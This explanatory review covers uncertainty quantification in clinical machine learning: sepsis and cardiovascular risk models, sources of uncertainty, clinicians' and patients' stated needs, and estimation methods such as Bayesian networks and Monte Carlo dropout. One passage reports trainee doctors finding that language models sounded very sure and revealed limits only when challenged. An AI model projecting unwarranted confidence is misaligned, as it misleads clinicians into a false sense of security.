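# Uncertainty quantification for clinical machine learning and the missing input of clinicians

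## What uncertainty means for a clinical prediction

A clinical prediction model takes what a clinic has recorded about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and returns the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. These models range from regression equations with a few terms to neural networks. Clinical decision support systems show the result to a doctor or nurse, who uses it to decide whom to treat, test or watch. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far each prediction may be wrong, or how much it might change with other data or another model. Most medical models still don't provide this estimate. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two calculators for traumatic brain injury, CRASH and IMPACT. CRASH gives a sample patient a 59% risk of death or severe disability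 at six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%, while IMPACT gives only single figures.

Suppose a model in an emergency department estimates that a patient has a 31% risk of sepsis, a response to infection that makes the organs fail. If the model is sound, the doctor can conclude that about 31 of 100 patients with the same recorded values have sepsis, but cannot tell from the figure whether this patient is one of them.

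The screen might also show an interval. If it runs from 29 to 33%, other plausible versions of the model would have produced nearly the same figure, and the doctor can use the 31% as given. An interval of 5 to 95% makes the same prediction of little use, because the patient could be well enough to go home or could need antibiotics at once. The doctor then does better to rely on examination and further tests. Even with the narrow interval, the diagnosis is uncertain, since 69 of the 100 patients do not have sepsis.

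### Probability, uncertainty about it, and average accuracy

Readers easily confuse the 31%, the interval around it and the model's published accuracy. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) use two patients from a public heart disease dataset to distinguish a predicted probability from its stability. They drew 1,000 random resamples of the data, fitted a model to each and recorded both patients' risks. The two risks were similar, 55% and 65%, but one varied about twice as much across the 1,000 models, with a standard deviation of 15.3 percentage points compared with 7.6 for the other.

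Some statisticians argue that a probability of 31% already expresses uncertainty about the outcome, and that reporting uncertainty about the probability itself only complicates the consultation. Riley and colleagues partly agree and do not want every patient to see an interval, but they show that ignoring this uncertainty can change the decision. In their example, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer reached 5%. The fitted equation put his risk at 5.1%, which favours a biopsy, but the average over the whole distribution of estimates was 4.7%, which does not. Such reversals mostly affect patients whose risk is close to a decision threshold.

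Average accuracy describes how well a model performs over many patients. Developers usually report discrimination, meaning how well the model ranks sick patients above well ones. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen well one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product that runs inside hospital record software. The AUROC was 0.86 across 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, using the highest score from each stay. But only 14.5% of the stays in which the score reached 25, the developer's suggested starting threshold, involved sepsis.

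Sepsis occurred in about 33 of every 1,000 stays, and the threshold flagged about 20 of them. It also flagged about 120 of the 967 stays without sepsis, so about 20 of the 140 alerts were correct. A doctor who read 0.86 as the chance that an alert is correct would overestimate that chance about sixfold.

A model that ranks patients well can still give wrong percentages. Its percentages are calibrated if, of 100 patients given a 31% risk of sepsis, about 31 have it. Suppose a model doubled every risk, giving 20% to patients whose true rate is 10% and 62% to those whose true rate is 31%. The order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but every percentage would be wrong. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models for ten-year cardiovascular risk, compared on 2 million UK patients. Their AUROCs were nearly the same, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776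 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overstated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold for preventive treatment, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

Calibration is an average over all patients who receive the same predicted risk. A model can be well calibrated even though one patient's predicted risk would change a lot if the developers retrained the model on different patients.

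All of this assumes that the output is the probability of a stated event. The Epic score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 31 does not mean a 31% risk. The probability also depends on the time frame. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the same model at four US health systems. Of the predictions above the alert threshold, 2 to 4% were followed by sepsis within four hours, and 13 to 26% by sepsis at some point in the stay.

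### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers also divide uncertainty by whether a better model could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with the best possible model for the information used. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a recording with a disconnected lead. If a lead disconnects during an electrocardiogram (ECG), part of the heart's signal is missing, and neither a better model nor a cardiologist can recover it from the trace, so the ECG has to be recorded again.

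Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is best, and more or better data could reduce it. It arises, for example, when a hospital applies an ECG classifier to recordings from a machine absent from the training data. A cardiologist may still read those recordings without trouble.

The two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies, but de Jong and colleagues warn that current methods cannot reliably measure them separately in classification. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026), most clinical systems merge both into one confidence score.

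The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what information is available. Suppose the laboratory has not yet returned the sepsis patient's lactate, a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. For a model that works without lactate, the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric because no amount of training would remove it, but the doctor can reduce it by waiting for the result. Published classifications disagree on such cases. Tsaneva-Atanasova, Pederzanil and Laviola (2025), in *Decoding uncertainty for clinical decision-making*, classify incomplete records as aleatoric uncertainty, while Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, classify missing data as epistemic. Many texts call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible". Clinicians should read this as irreducible with the current inputs, since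 another test may still reduce it.

Barreñada and colleagues add that a patient has no single true risk. An estimated risk is the event rate in the group of patients who share the patient's recorded values. Adding lactate to those values puts the patient in a different group, with a different rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

### Where the uncertainty enters

Part of the uncertainty is in the data before anyone fits a model. Blood pressure varies through the day, and every instrument has limited precision. Van Calster and colleagues point out that biomarker levels vary with the assay kit and that ultrasound readings vary with the examiner. If these errors differ systematically between hospitals, a model calibrated at one will be miscalibrated at another.

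Records also have gaps, which can occur where they do the most harm. Epic advises against relying on its sepsis score during the first hour unless a complete blood count is available. Wong and colleagues found that 9.8 to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, before they had a usable score.

The labels a model learns from are uncertain too. In the same study, a computer rule labelled the sepsis cases by searching the records for cultures, antibiotics and signs of organ dysfunction. Such rules do not fully agree with physicians who review the charts, and this one could count only patients whom staff had tested and treated for infection. In imaging, the labels come from experts who disagree with one another. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025)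 reports work on lung nodules in which the regions of uncertain outline corresponded to disagreements between radiologists. A model trained on one radiologist's outline per scan would hide those disagreements.

Training on too few patients makes the fitted model unstable. Riley and colleagues used the same method to build two models of 30-day mortality after a heart attack, one on 40,830 patients and the other on a random 500 of them. Of those 500, 35 died. The model built on 500 patients estimated one patient's risk at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%.

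Distribution shift, a difference between the patients, equipment or practice in training and those in use, adds further uncertainty. Sepsis rates at the four health systems in the Epic study ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. The score threshold that identified 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37, even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients. A patient with a score of 31 would have reached the threshold at the University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University, but not at Emory or MetroHealth.

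Barreñada and colleagues measured the combined effect of these sources. They used 59,400 models to estimate the risk of cancer for each of 100 patients with ovarian tumours. The models differed in their random sample of training patients, algorithm, settings, definitions of measurements, handling of missing data, and the hospital that supplied the training data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). When only the random sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training patients, and 4 points with 10,000. When everything varied, the span was 46 points with 400 patients and still 39 with 10,000. In that last case, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk was above a 10% treatment threshold. The mean AUROC stayed at 0.92 or 0.93 throughout.

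The training data in that experiment were synthetic, generated from real records, and cancer was common among the patients, which widens the spans. But every model started from the same six predictors, which narrows them. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019) found a similar problem in real English primary care records. Modelling choices considerably changed individuals' predicted cardiovascular risks, but the usual population-level measures did not show this instability. Extrapolated to England, the results suggest that the choice of model could wrongly mark 3.8 million people for statins.

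An interval of 29 to 33% may therefore be far too narrow for the patient with a 31% risk. An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty from sampling the training patients, the one source of uncertainty that shrinks quickly with more data. Barreñada and colleagues do not conclude that hospitals should stop using such models. Decisions based on a model can improve outcomes across a population even when an equally useful model would have led to different advice for some of the same patients.

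### Forms and uses of an estimate

An estimate of uncertainty can reach the clinician in several forms.

| Form | What the clinician might see |
|---|---|
| Number | A sepsis risk of 31% with a separate confidence score |
| Interval | A sepsis risk of 31%, range 29 to 33% |
| Set of diagnoses | Sepsis, pulmonary embolism or heart failure, in a list built to contain the true answer at a chosen rate |
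| Uncertainty map | A chest X-ray with colour over the areas where the model is unsure |
| Flag | A risk score with a warning that the patient is unlike those in the training data |
| Abstention | No score, and a request that a clinician assess the case unaided |

The most familiar use of uncertainty is to inform a decision, and two people can make different choices based on the same interval. Riley and colleagues imagine a predicted prostate cancer risk of 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old man with several other illnesses may consider the whole range low enough to decline a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old may worry about the 10% and want more information.

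An uncertainty estimate can also prompt a further test or analysis. De Jong and colleagues cite a proposal to run a heart perfusion scan only when an ECG classifier is uncertain. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a sepsis system that uses a language model to weigh 19 possible diagnoses when the risk score falls in a range of high uncertainty.

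A third use of uncertainty estimates is to direct clinicians' attention. A neurologist needs about two hours to score one night of brain recordings for sleep stages. A classifier could label the stretches where its confidence is high and leave the rest for the neurologist to check.

Finally, software can withhold a prediction. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that labels a case "indeterminate" when the data look unlike its training examples. It gave this label to roughly 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with sepsis.

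COMPOSER's indeterminate label sharply reduced false alarms, but Shashikumar and colleagues write that it is "not readily obvious" how users should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest splitting the label by risk score and amount of missing data, so that some cases could lead to a recommendation such as ordering more laboratory tests. *CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) instead presents a conceptual framework organized around actions. Software would request missing data, alert the clinician when further testing will not help, refer high-risk decisions to a person, respect or escalate conflicts with mandatory protocols, or advise a later reassessment. The framework leaves the thresholds for each action to individual hospitals.

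There are many methods for producing the estimates, but Lechuga López and colleagues found that many approaches lack clinician input and that there is no agreement in the field on which measures of uncertainty are clinically meaningful. Developers usually choose both the form an estimate takes and how it is used. The doctor whose patient has a 31% prediction may receive an interval when it would be more useful to know which test to order next.

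## How seldom clinicians are asked, and what they ask for

It is hard to establish how often developers of uncertainty methods consult clinicians. Lechuga López and colleagues report a lack of clinician input but give no figure for it. For each paper, they set out to record the method, the medical field, the dataset and task, and whether the code was public, but not who had helped design the method. Their judgement carries some weight because they have read widely in the field, but other researchers cannot check it against a number. A limited search found no audit of clinicians' participation in research on uncertainty.

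Reviewers have counted how often researchers study the people who read uncertainty estimates, and have tallied what clinicians do in medical AI projects of all kinds.

### Studies of the people who read the estimate

De Jong and colleagues reviewed machine learning on electrical recordings from the heart, brain, eyes and muscles. They searched four databases for work from before 2024 and found 53 papers that dealt with uncertainty. In 14 of these, the researchers stated or implied that the estimate was meant for a person to read. None of the 14 teams connected their estimate to a thorough study of how different ways of presenting uncertainty affect the reader.

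De Jong and colleagues give two examples. Gill and colleagues built a program that searches for focal cortical dysplasia, a malformation of the brain that can cause epilepsy. It produces one map of the probability of a lesion at each point and another of how much that probability varies. The clinician has to combine the two maps, and it is not known how well they help distinguish true lesions from false alarms. Mendoza and colleagues converted uncertainty estimates into phrases such as "Cannot rule out", "Consider" and "Possible". These may be easier to understand than percentages, but two doctors could read "Consider" as quite different risks, and the effect on interpretation is unknown.

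The review's recommendations have the same weakness. De Jong and colleagues advise developers to show clinicians a well-calibrated probability because they believe it is the easiest form to interpret, but they also write that research on how clinicians interact with predicted uncertainty is lacking. Their counts are also limited because one person selected the papers and extracted the data.

The gap extends to software that doctors can already use. A scoping review of 130 deployed decision support systems, nearly all meant for clinicians, found that 68 presented a probability alone, such as a 70% risk. A few added a confidence interval. Only one system's developers tested how its "unsure" output affected the overall decision, by checking whether it reduced missed cases. That test is useful for checking the model, but it doesn't show what doctors do with a patient whom the software has labelled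 "unsure". The review excluded imaging software, where much of the research on uncertainty takes place.

A probability shown without explanation can confuse even a careful reader. One public calculator for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, returned 30.9% with the label "low risk" for a test patient. This could mean that 31% of similar patients have sleep apnoea, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it is present for 31% of the time asleep. Developers could find out how doctors interpret the number by asking a few of them to explain it in their own words.

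Older work concentrated on the methods. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (2022) covers 30 studies, 24 of them on medical imaging. The most common method was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. The studies reported their results too differently for the reviewers to pool them. The reviewers hoped that uncertainty estimates would increase clinicians' trust by catching rare but important errors, and asked for standard ways to report the measures.

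Clinicians may have contributed to a project even if it had no user study. For example, a cardiologist may have chosen which heart rhythms a model should recognise and told the engineers which mistakes would be dangerous, even if nobody tested how other cardiologists read the output. De Jong and colleagues describe one paper, by Elul and colleagues, that starts from three things clinicians need: an estimate of uncertainty, a way to handle conditions absent from the training data, and a warning when the model fails to generalise.

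Counting the doctors among a paper's authors does not show whether the team consulted the intended users. A professor who co-writes a paper may work very differently from the junior doctor who will see the software's output at night. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, in *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support* (2025), cite earlier studies in which senior and junior doctors used decision support differently.

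### What clinicians do in medical AI projects

Reviews of medical AI that are not about uncertainty give more detail about clinicians' work. *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease* (Yu, Amini and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 studies of software that outlines the heart and its large vessels on CT scans. Clinicians evaluated the software in two of the studies, and only those two built clinical knowledge into the model's design. In many of the others, clinicians had no further role after drawing the outlines used to train the model.

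Drawing those outlines can take a lot of skilled work. In one of the 14 studies, which used scans from 3,750 patients, 17 resident physicians drew the outlines, three junior radiologists reviewed them and a senior radiologist looked at any remaining concerns. According to Yu and colleagues, the team did not measure how much the annotators disagreed, although such disagreement is itself a source of uncertainty. Ten of the 14 studies used only public datasets, in which the scans came with outlines. The clinicians who drew them may never have spoken to the people who later trained a model on them, so counting labelling as clinician input would make these projects look more collaborative than they were.

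Teams that ask clinicians to do more than label data often consult them late. *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues, 2022) identifies 24 studies in which a team designed a new tool and collected clinicians' opinions of it. In 19 of them, the team consulted clinicians mostly in the later stages, and in the other five, throughout. A doctor who first sees a tool near the end can still point out a confusing screen, but by then the team has usually settled what the model predicts, and changing that would mean starting again.

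*Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies in which clinical staff helped to develop, test or introduce a system. Only eight described their approach as co-design, co-creation or participatory design. Physicians took part in nearly all the projects, nurses in many, and other professions occasionally. Staff mainly helped to define requirements, fit the model to clinical routines and design explanations of its output. In several projects they also influenced which data the team used, how the team labelled the data and how the results appeared on screen. Rambach and colleagues warn that staff can be formally involved but have little influence on decisions.

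Even teams that consult clinicians early may consult only a few. Van Dort and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of hospital software that explains how a model reached its output. Four teams consulted health professionals before designing the software and again at several later stages, but two of those four had only two participants in the first stage. In one of these two projects, two senior clinicians shaped the initial requirements for a tool to support diagnosis and prognosis.

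The reviews by Tulk Jesso, Rambach and Van Dort and their colleagues all included only projects in which clinicians had taken part. Developers who never spoke to a clinician do not appear in the figures, so the figures cannot show how common consultation is and probably make the field look better than it is. The figures also err in the other direction, because teams do not publish everything they do. Van Dort and colleagues note that some teams may have consulted users earlier without reporting it, and Rambach and colleagues recorded undescribed activities as "not reported" instead of assuming they had not happened.

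Clinicians' lack of time, one of the common barriers that Rambach and colleagues found, explains part of the problem. It affects even research that sets out to hear from clinicians. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) invited 26 clinicians and 11 AI experts to an interview, and eight of each accepted. Of the 18 clinicians who declined, eight said they had no time and ten gave no reason. Those who find time for an interview may be more interested in AI than their colleagues, which would make their answers less typical.

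### Radiotherapy staff: mark the part to check

The most detailed evidence of what clinicians want comes from radiotherapy. Before treatment, staff outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan so they can aim the radiation at the tumour and spare the organs. Many hospitals now use software to draw these outlines, but clinicians must still check and correct them, which takes time. If the software could mark the parts of an outline that are uncertain, clinicians could check those first.

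For *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy* (2024), Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues held group sessions at four hospitals in the Netherlands and Belgium that already used automatic outlining software. The participants were radiation oncologists (the doctors in charge of treatment) and radiation therapists. Most had used automatic outlining for a year or more but did not know that software could estimate its own uncertainty. After the researchers explained the idea, all the participants agreed that it would help.

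In a second session, the participants gave each of ten displays an overall score from 0 to 5. Some displays showed one rating for a whole organ or other structure, some showed one for each slice of the scan, and some showed one for each point along or around the outline. Some used two colours and others a continuous scale. The four highest and three lowest average scores were as follows.

| Display | Mean overall score |
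|---|---|
| Outline in green where the model is confident and red where it is not | 3.87 |
| One green or red light for the whole structure | 3.23 |
| Outline coloured on a continuous scale | 3.20 |
| Continuous uncertainty map that includes the area around the outline | 3.11 |
| Green or red light for each slice, with lines showing radiation dose | 1.79 |
| Percentage gauge for each slice | 1.77 |
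| Percentage gauge for the whole structure | 1.73 |

The display at the top of the table marks places on the outline in two colours, while the one at the bottom rates the whole structure on a continuous scale, so they differ in two ways. Two colours scored higher than a continuous scale both on the outline (3.87 against 3.20) and for the whole structure (3.23 against 1.73). The scale scored much higher on the outline than in a gauge, perhaps because on the outline it also showed the clinician where to look.

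Many participants explained their choice by saying they had a "binary mind". They worried that colleagues would interpret the same percentage differently, and that even one person's interpretation might change from day to day. If they had to use percentages, they wanted the profession to agree on a threshold for trusting the outline, which would turn the percentage back into a yes or no.

Someone therefore has to choose the threshold between green and red, and a clinician who sees only the colour cannot tell how close the case was to it. Developers often choose it without a clinical reason. In the scoping review of deployed systems, 35 papers explained how the software turned its output into categories such as low and high risk, and 17 of them used an arbitrary threshold. The radiotherapy staff were asking for a simple display and for a say in the rule that sets the colour.

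Several groups also suggested a display that was not among the ten. They wanted to see a single light for each organ first, and the red and green outline only if that light was red. A green light could save them from reviewing the organ in detail. A light for each slice would save less work, because they would still have to go through every slice.

Some participants wanted the software to take the radiation dose into account as well. If an outline is doubtful in a region that will receive very little radiation, correcting it would make no difference to the treatment, so they suggested that the light could stay green. The software would then have to estimate both whether an error is likely and whether it would matter to the patient. Others thought that dose information would overload the display, although it seemed more useful for treatments that staff adjust while the patient is waiting.

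Most participants also liked the idea of an alternative outline from another model. But they saw choosing between the two as a waste of time and would have preferred the system to pick the better one. The system can do this only if its uncertainty estimates are good enough to rank the outlines correctly.

These preferences come from a small group. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues report 16 participants, ten oncologists and six therapists, but their table lists 19, with nine therapists, so it is unclear how many people contributed to the averages. Some participants discussed the displays before scoring them, and some gave only zeros and fives. The researchers found no significant difference between oncologists and therapists, but with so few people they could easily have missed one. Participants judged example pictures and did not use the displays on real patients. They scored how much time they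 expected to save, but the researchers did not measure the time actually saved.

### Intensive care staff: show where the uncertainty comes from

Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, interviewed five critical care clinicians at a children's hospital about a model not yet in clinical use. The model calculates the probability of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes from measurements such as heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure. The clinicians cared more about the source of the model's uncertainty than about the amount, although the researchers had expected the clinicians' trust to depend on the amount.

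All five clinicians wanted to know which measurements had changed the predicted risk and which had changed the uncertainty. Gaps in the data are routine in intensive care, for example because a lead has fallen off or staff have only recently connected the patient to the monitor. Four said they paid less attention to a model's output when they knew about such a problem. If the uncertainty estimate came with its cause, they could act on it, for instance by having a nurse reattach a loose lead.

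The clinicians said that a rising risk score would always make them reassess the patient, however uncertain it was. This makes sense when the response is a quick look at a child who is already in intensive care, but it might not when the response carries its own risks, as surgery does. Their answers therefore do not automatically apply to other decisions.

Harrigan and colleagues also showed the five clinicians three rough sketches of how the screen might look. All five first preferred the sketch that showed the predicted value and its error together. But when the interviewers asked how it might affect their plans for a patient, the clinicians talked mainly about the predicted value. A second sketch used a spatial cue to make the less uncertain stretches stand out. Two clinicians called it unintuitive, but it led all five to discuss how risk and uncertainty were related. They distrusted the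 third sketch, which used colour to show uncertainty, because it reminded them of a faulty monitor.

The most popular display prompted little thought about uncertainty. The study included only five people at one hospital, so it cannot settle which sketch is best, nor was it meant to. It does show that the display clinicians like may not be the one that gets them to use the information. To learn whether either display improves decisions, researchers have to run experiments in which clinicians work through cases with and without it.

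### Diagnosticians: let the software admit that it does not know

For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed five radiologists, four urologists and two radiation oncologists in Belgium. They asked these 11 physicians to imagine a tool that would help interpret prostate scans and avoid unnecessary biopsies. Seven of the physicians had already used some form of AI in their work.

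Physicians repeatedly complained that AI gives an answer even when a physician would remain undecided or consider several possibilities. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," one radiologist told the researchers. Most developers have given these physicians little reason to think otherwise, but there are exceptions. The sepsis model COMPOSER, for example, can return "indeterminate".

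The physicians thought that AI could be most valuable in the "gray zones" of diagnosis, where the scan does not give a clear answer, but they also had the least confidence in it there. An uncertainty estimate for each patient would be most useful in these cases, because a high average accuracy could come mostly from easy scans. The physicians also wanted to see average measures before AI entered routine practice, including error rates, the number of false positives and proof that results are reproducible. The complaint about software that always answers, however, concerns its behaviour with a single patient.

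Trainee general practitioners in Germany had a similar concern about language models. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), most of those interviewed said that the models made them feel less uncertain about a diagnosis, mainly by confirming what they already thought. They also noticed that a model could sound very sure and reveal its limitations only when they challenged it. They recognised that feeling more confident did not necessarily make them more accurate, and one spoke of a "false sense of security" when the model came up with the same idea.

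These groups ask for different things partly because their work differs. Radiotherapy staff check many outlines and want to know which ones they can pass quickly. Intensive care staff watch the same patient for hours and can often correct a problem with the data. A radiologist deciding whether a man needs a biopsy may be better served by a clear statement that the result is uncertain than by a forced answer. The red and green outline comes from one small radiotherapy study, which is too little evidence for a general rule in medicine.

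Lack of experience also limits what clinicians can ask for. In a survey of about 45 mental health clinicians, reported in *AI for mental health* (2025), 44.4% had no formal knowledge of AI and another 33.3% had minimal familiarity. None of the eight clinicians interviewed for the same study had used an AI tool. These clinicians can describe their work and the decisions they find difficult, but their choice between two unfamiliar displays is weaker evidence and may change after a few weeks of use.

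### What patients want to hear

Patients also have an interest in these choices, because a doctor may pass the prediction on to them. Riley and colleagues consulted patient and public groups while preparing their recommendations on risk estimates. Some of these groups were advising a project on fair and representative data for healthcare AI, and another was for people affected by Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer that usually starts in bone. Members generally wanted to know how uncertain their own prediction was so they could consider it when choosing between options.

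One member of the sarcoma group remembered a consultant giving a patient a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable that figure was. The member thought an interval around it might have led to a different treatment and would have helped the family weigh the likely benefit against the side effects. The member considered it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware that any prediction is uncertain, but accepted that some patients would not want the details and that the details might not matter to someone with only one possible treatment.

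These were conversations, not a study, so they cannot show how many patients share the view. People who volunteer to advise researchers may well want more information than most. Riley and colleagues use the conversations to argue that the uncertainty should be available when a patient asks, and they leave the doctor to judge how much to explain.

The 16 patients Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed for the Belgian prostate cancer study also differed in what they wanted. Some wanted more information so that they could take part in decisions, while others preferred to rely on their physician. Several asked where the software's information came from and who had supplied it. They wanted a health professional to explain the result and relate it to their own case. Sending a patient a percentage with an interval and no explanation would not meet that wish.

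How a doctor explains uncertainty may matter as much as whether the doctor mentions it. Members of the public who advised on *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* (2026) said that unexplained uncertainty could cause anxiety. They found it more reassuring when they also heard who was responsible for their care and how people supervised the software. In the trial, staff told one group of surgical patients that information from AI may be general or uncertain, and explained how clinicians interpret it for each person. These patients reported less uncertainty about the information than patients who received supportive conversation without the explanation.

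## Estimating uncertainty by comparing several models

Staff can explain a prediction's uncertainty to a patient only if the software estimates it. Many estimation methods rely on the fact that different models can fit the same training data about equally well. Developers normally keep one of these models and discard the rest. If they keep several and the models' predictions for a new patient differ widely, the training data are not enough to determine that patient's risk. A hospital with only one of the models could not tell that another, just as good on average, would have given a very different figure.

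Suppose five models estimate the risk that each of two patients has a disease. Patient A gets 50%, 48%, 52%, 49% and 51%. Patient B gets 5%, 95%, 10%, 90% and 50%. The average is 50% for both, but the models agree on roughly that figure only for patient A. For patient B, two models put the risk at 10% or lower and two put it at 90% or higher. The main methods differ in how they produce the set of models.

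### Bayesian neural networks

A neural network turns a patient's data into a prediction using adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights that fits the data well. A Bayesian neural network gives every possible set of weights a probability and averages their predictions.

The calculation starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each set of weights is before the developers look at any data. It also needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the outcomes in the training data if a given set of weights were correct. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the plausibility of each set of weights once the data are in:

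p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) ÷ p(D)

Here w stands for the weights and D for the training data. Dividing by p(D) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a new patient with data x, each set of weights then counts in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose there are two candidate models, equally plausible before training, and one gives a patient a risk of 20% while the other gives 60%. If the training data are ten times as probable under the first model, its posterior probability becomes 10/11 and the other's 1/11. The average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is about 24%.

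Statisticians can also do this for regression models with a modest number of terms. Riley and colleagues describe a Bayesian model by Fanconi and colleagues that estimates the risk of needing acute care after starting chemotherapy. Fanconi and colleagues suggested gathering more information about patients whose risk interval crossed a 20% threshold. They also found that the predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups, which single risk figures would not have shown.

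A large network can have millions of weights, and nobody can calculate p(D) or the average exactly, because both require a sum over every possible combination of weights. Developers can instead use an approximation called variational inference, in which they replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, such as a separate bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts the centre and width of each curve until the simpler distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. The developers then draw sets of weights from the simpler distribution and average the predictions.

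According to de Jong and colleagues, variational inference adds a lot of computation both in training and in use. Training can also become unstable, especially in big networks, and developers have to choose the prior, the shape of the simpler distribution and the number of samples.

Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling is slower but comes closer to the true posterior. The computer proposes one set of weights after another and accepts or rejects each according to its posterior probability. With enough accepted sets, the approximation can become as accurate as developers want, but this takes too long for large networks. De Jong and colleagues think the method suits recordings from the heart, brain and muscles, where networks and datasets are often small. They would accept a delay of hours or even days if it led to better diagnoses. Clinicians would have to decide where such a delay is tolerable,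 since it might be acceptable for an overnight sleep recording but would make a sepsis alert useless.

There is little evidence on whether the extra computing is worthwhile. De Jong and colleagues cite work by Chetkin and colleagues on classifying imagined movements from brain recordings. Sampling did better than an ensemble when used with one small network but made no significant difference with another.

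Even an exact Bayesian calculation can mislead if its assumptions are wrong. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model too simple to follow the pattern in the data. Every plausible version of the model can make nearly the same wrong prediction, so the estimated uncertainty is low.

### Gaussian processes

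A Gaussian process applies the same reasoning to curves instead of weights. To predict a patient's blood pressure from age, for example, developers first specify how quickly the similarity between two patients' blood pressures should fade as the age gap between them grows. Many curves fit that description. Each training patient's recorded blood pressure then makes curves that pass far from it less plausible. The curves that remain plausible lie close together at ages with many training patients and further apart at ages with few, and this spread measures the uncertainty.

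The method therefore gives wide intervals for patients unlike those in the training data. It suits small datasets and continuous outcomes. For instance, one team in the biosignal review by de Jong and colleagues used it to predict knee torque from muscle recordings. Few other teams used it, partly because most biosignal tasks involve sorting recordings into categories. Developers must also know or assume how much measurement error the data contain.

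Lechuga López and colleagues say that Gaussian processes give well-calibrated estimates but scale poorly. The standard calculation's computing time grows with the cube of the number of training patients, so ten times as many patients take about a thousand times as long. Approximations reduce the computing time, but a hospital with records from hundreds of thousands of patients cannot use the exact method.

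The estimates also depend on how similarity is defined. Similarity is hard to define for medical images, so developers may first use a neural network to condense each image into a short list of numbers and then apply the Gaussian process to those numbers. This fails if the network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same numbers as a familiar one, because the Gaussian process then cannot tell them apart. Wizgall and colleagues found that a version whose network was constrained to keep dissimilar inputs apart tracked the true uncertainty much better than a version without this constraint.

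### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the finished network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally stop doing this after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they keep switching units off when the network is in use and run the same patient's data through it many times. Each run uses a slightly different network. The average of the runs is the prediction, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

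Switching off a unit is equivalent to setting its weights to zero, so each run effectively uses a different set of weights. The method therefore roughly approximates a Bayesian neural network.

The method needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout, which is common in medical imaging. But De Jong and colleagues estimate that making a prediction this way takes roughly 50 to 100 times as much computation as a single prediction, and warn that this can be prohibitive for continuous monitoring of the heart or brain. The extra computation matters less for a scan that a radiologist will read an hour later.

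Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, measured how many runs the method needs. They trained a network on 1,466 cases of glioma, a type of brain tumour, and tested it on another 236. The network outlines the tumour on a magnetic resonance scan and predicts its grade and two genetic features. The average uncertainty levelled off after about 20 to 30 runs, so 100 runs would have added little.

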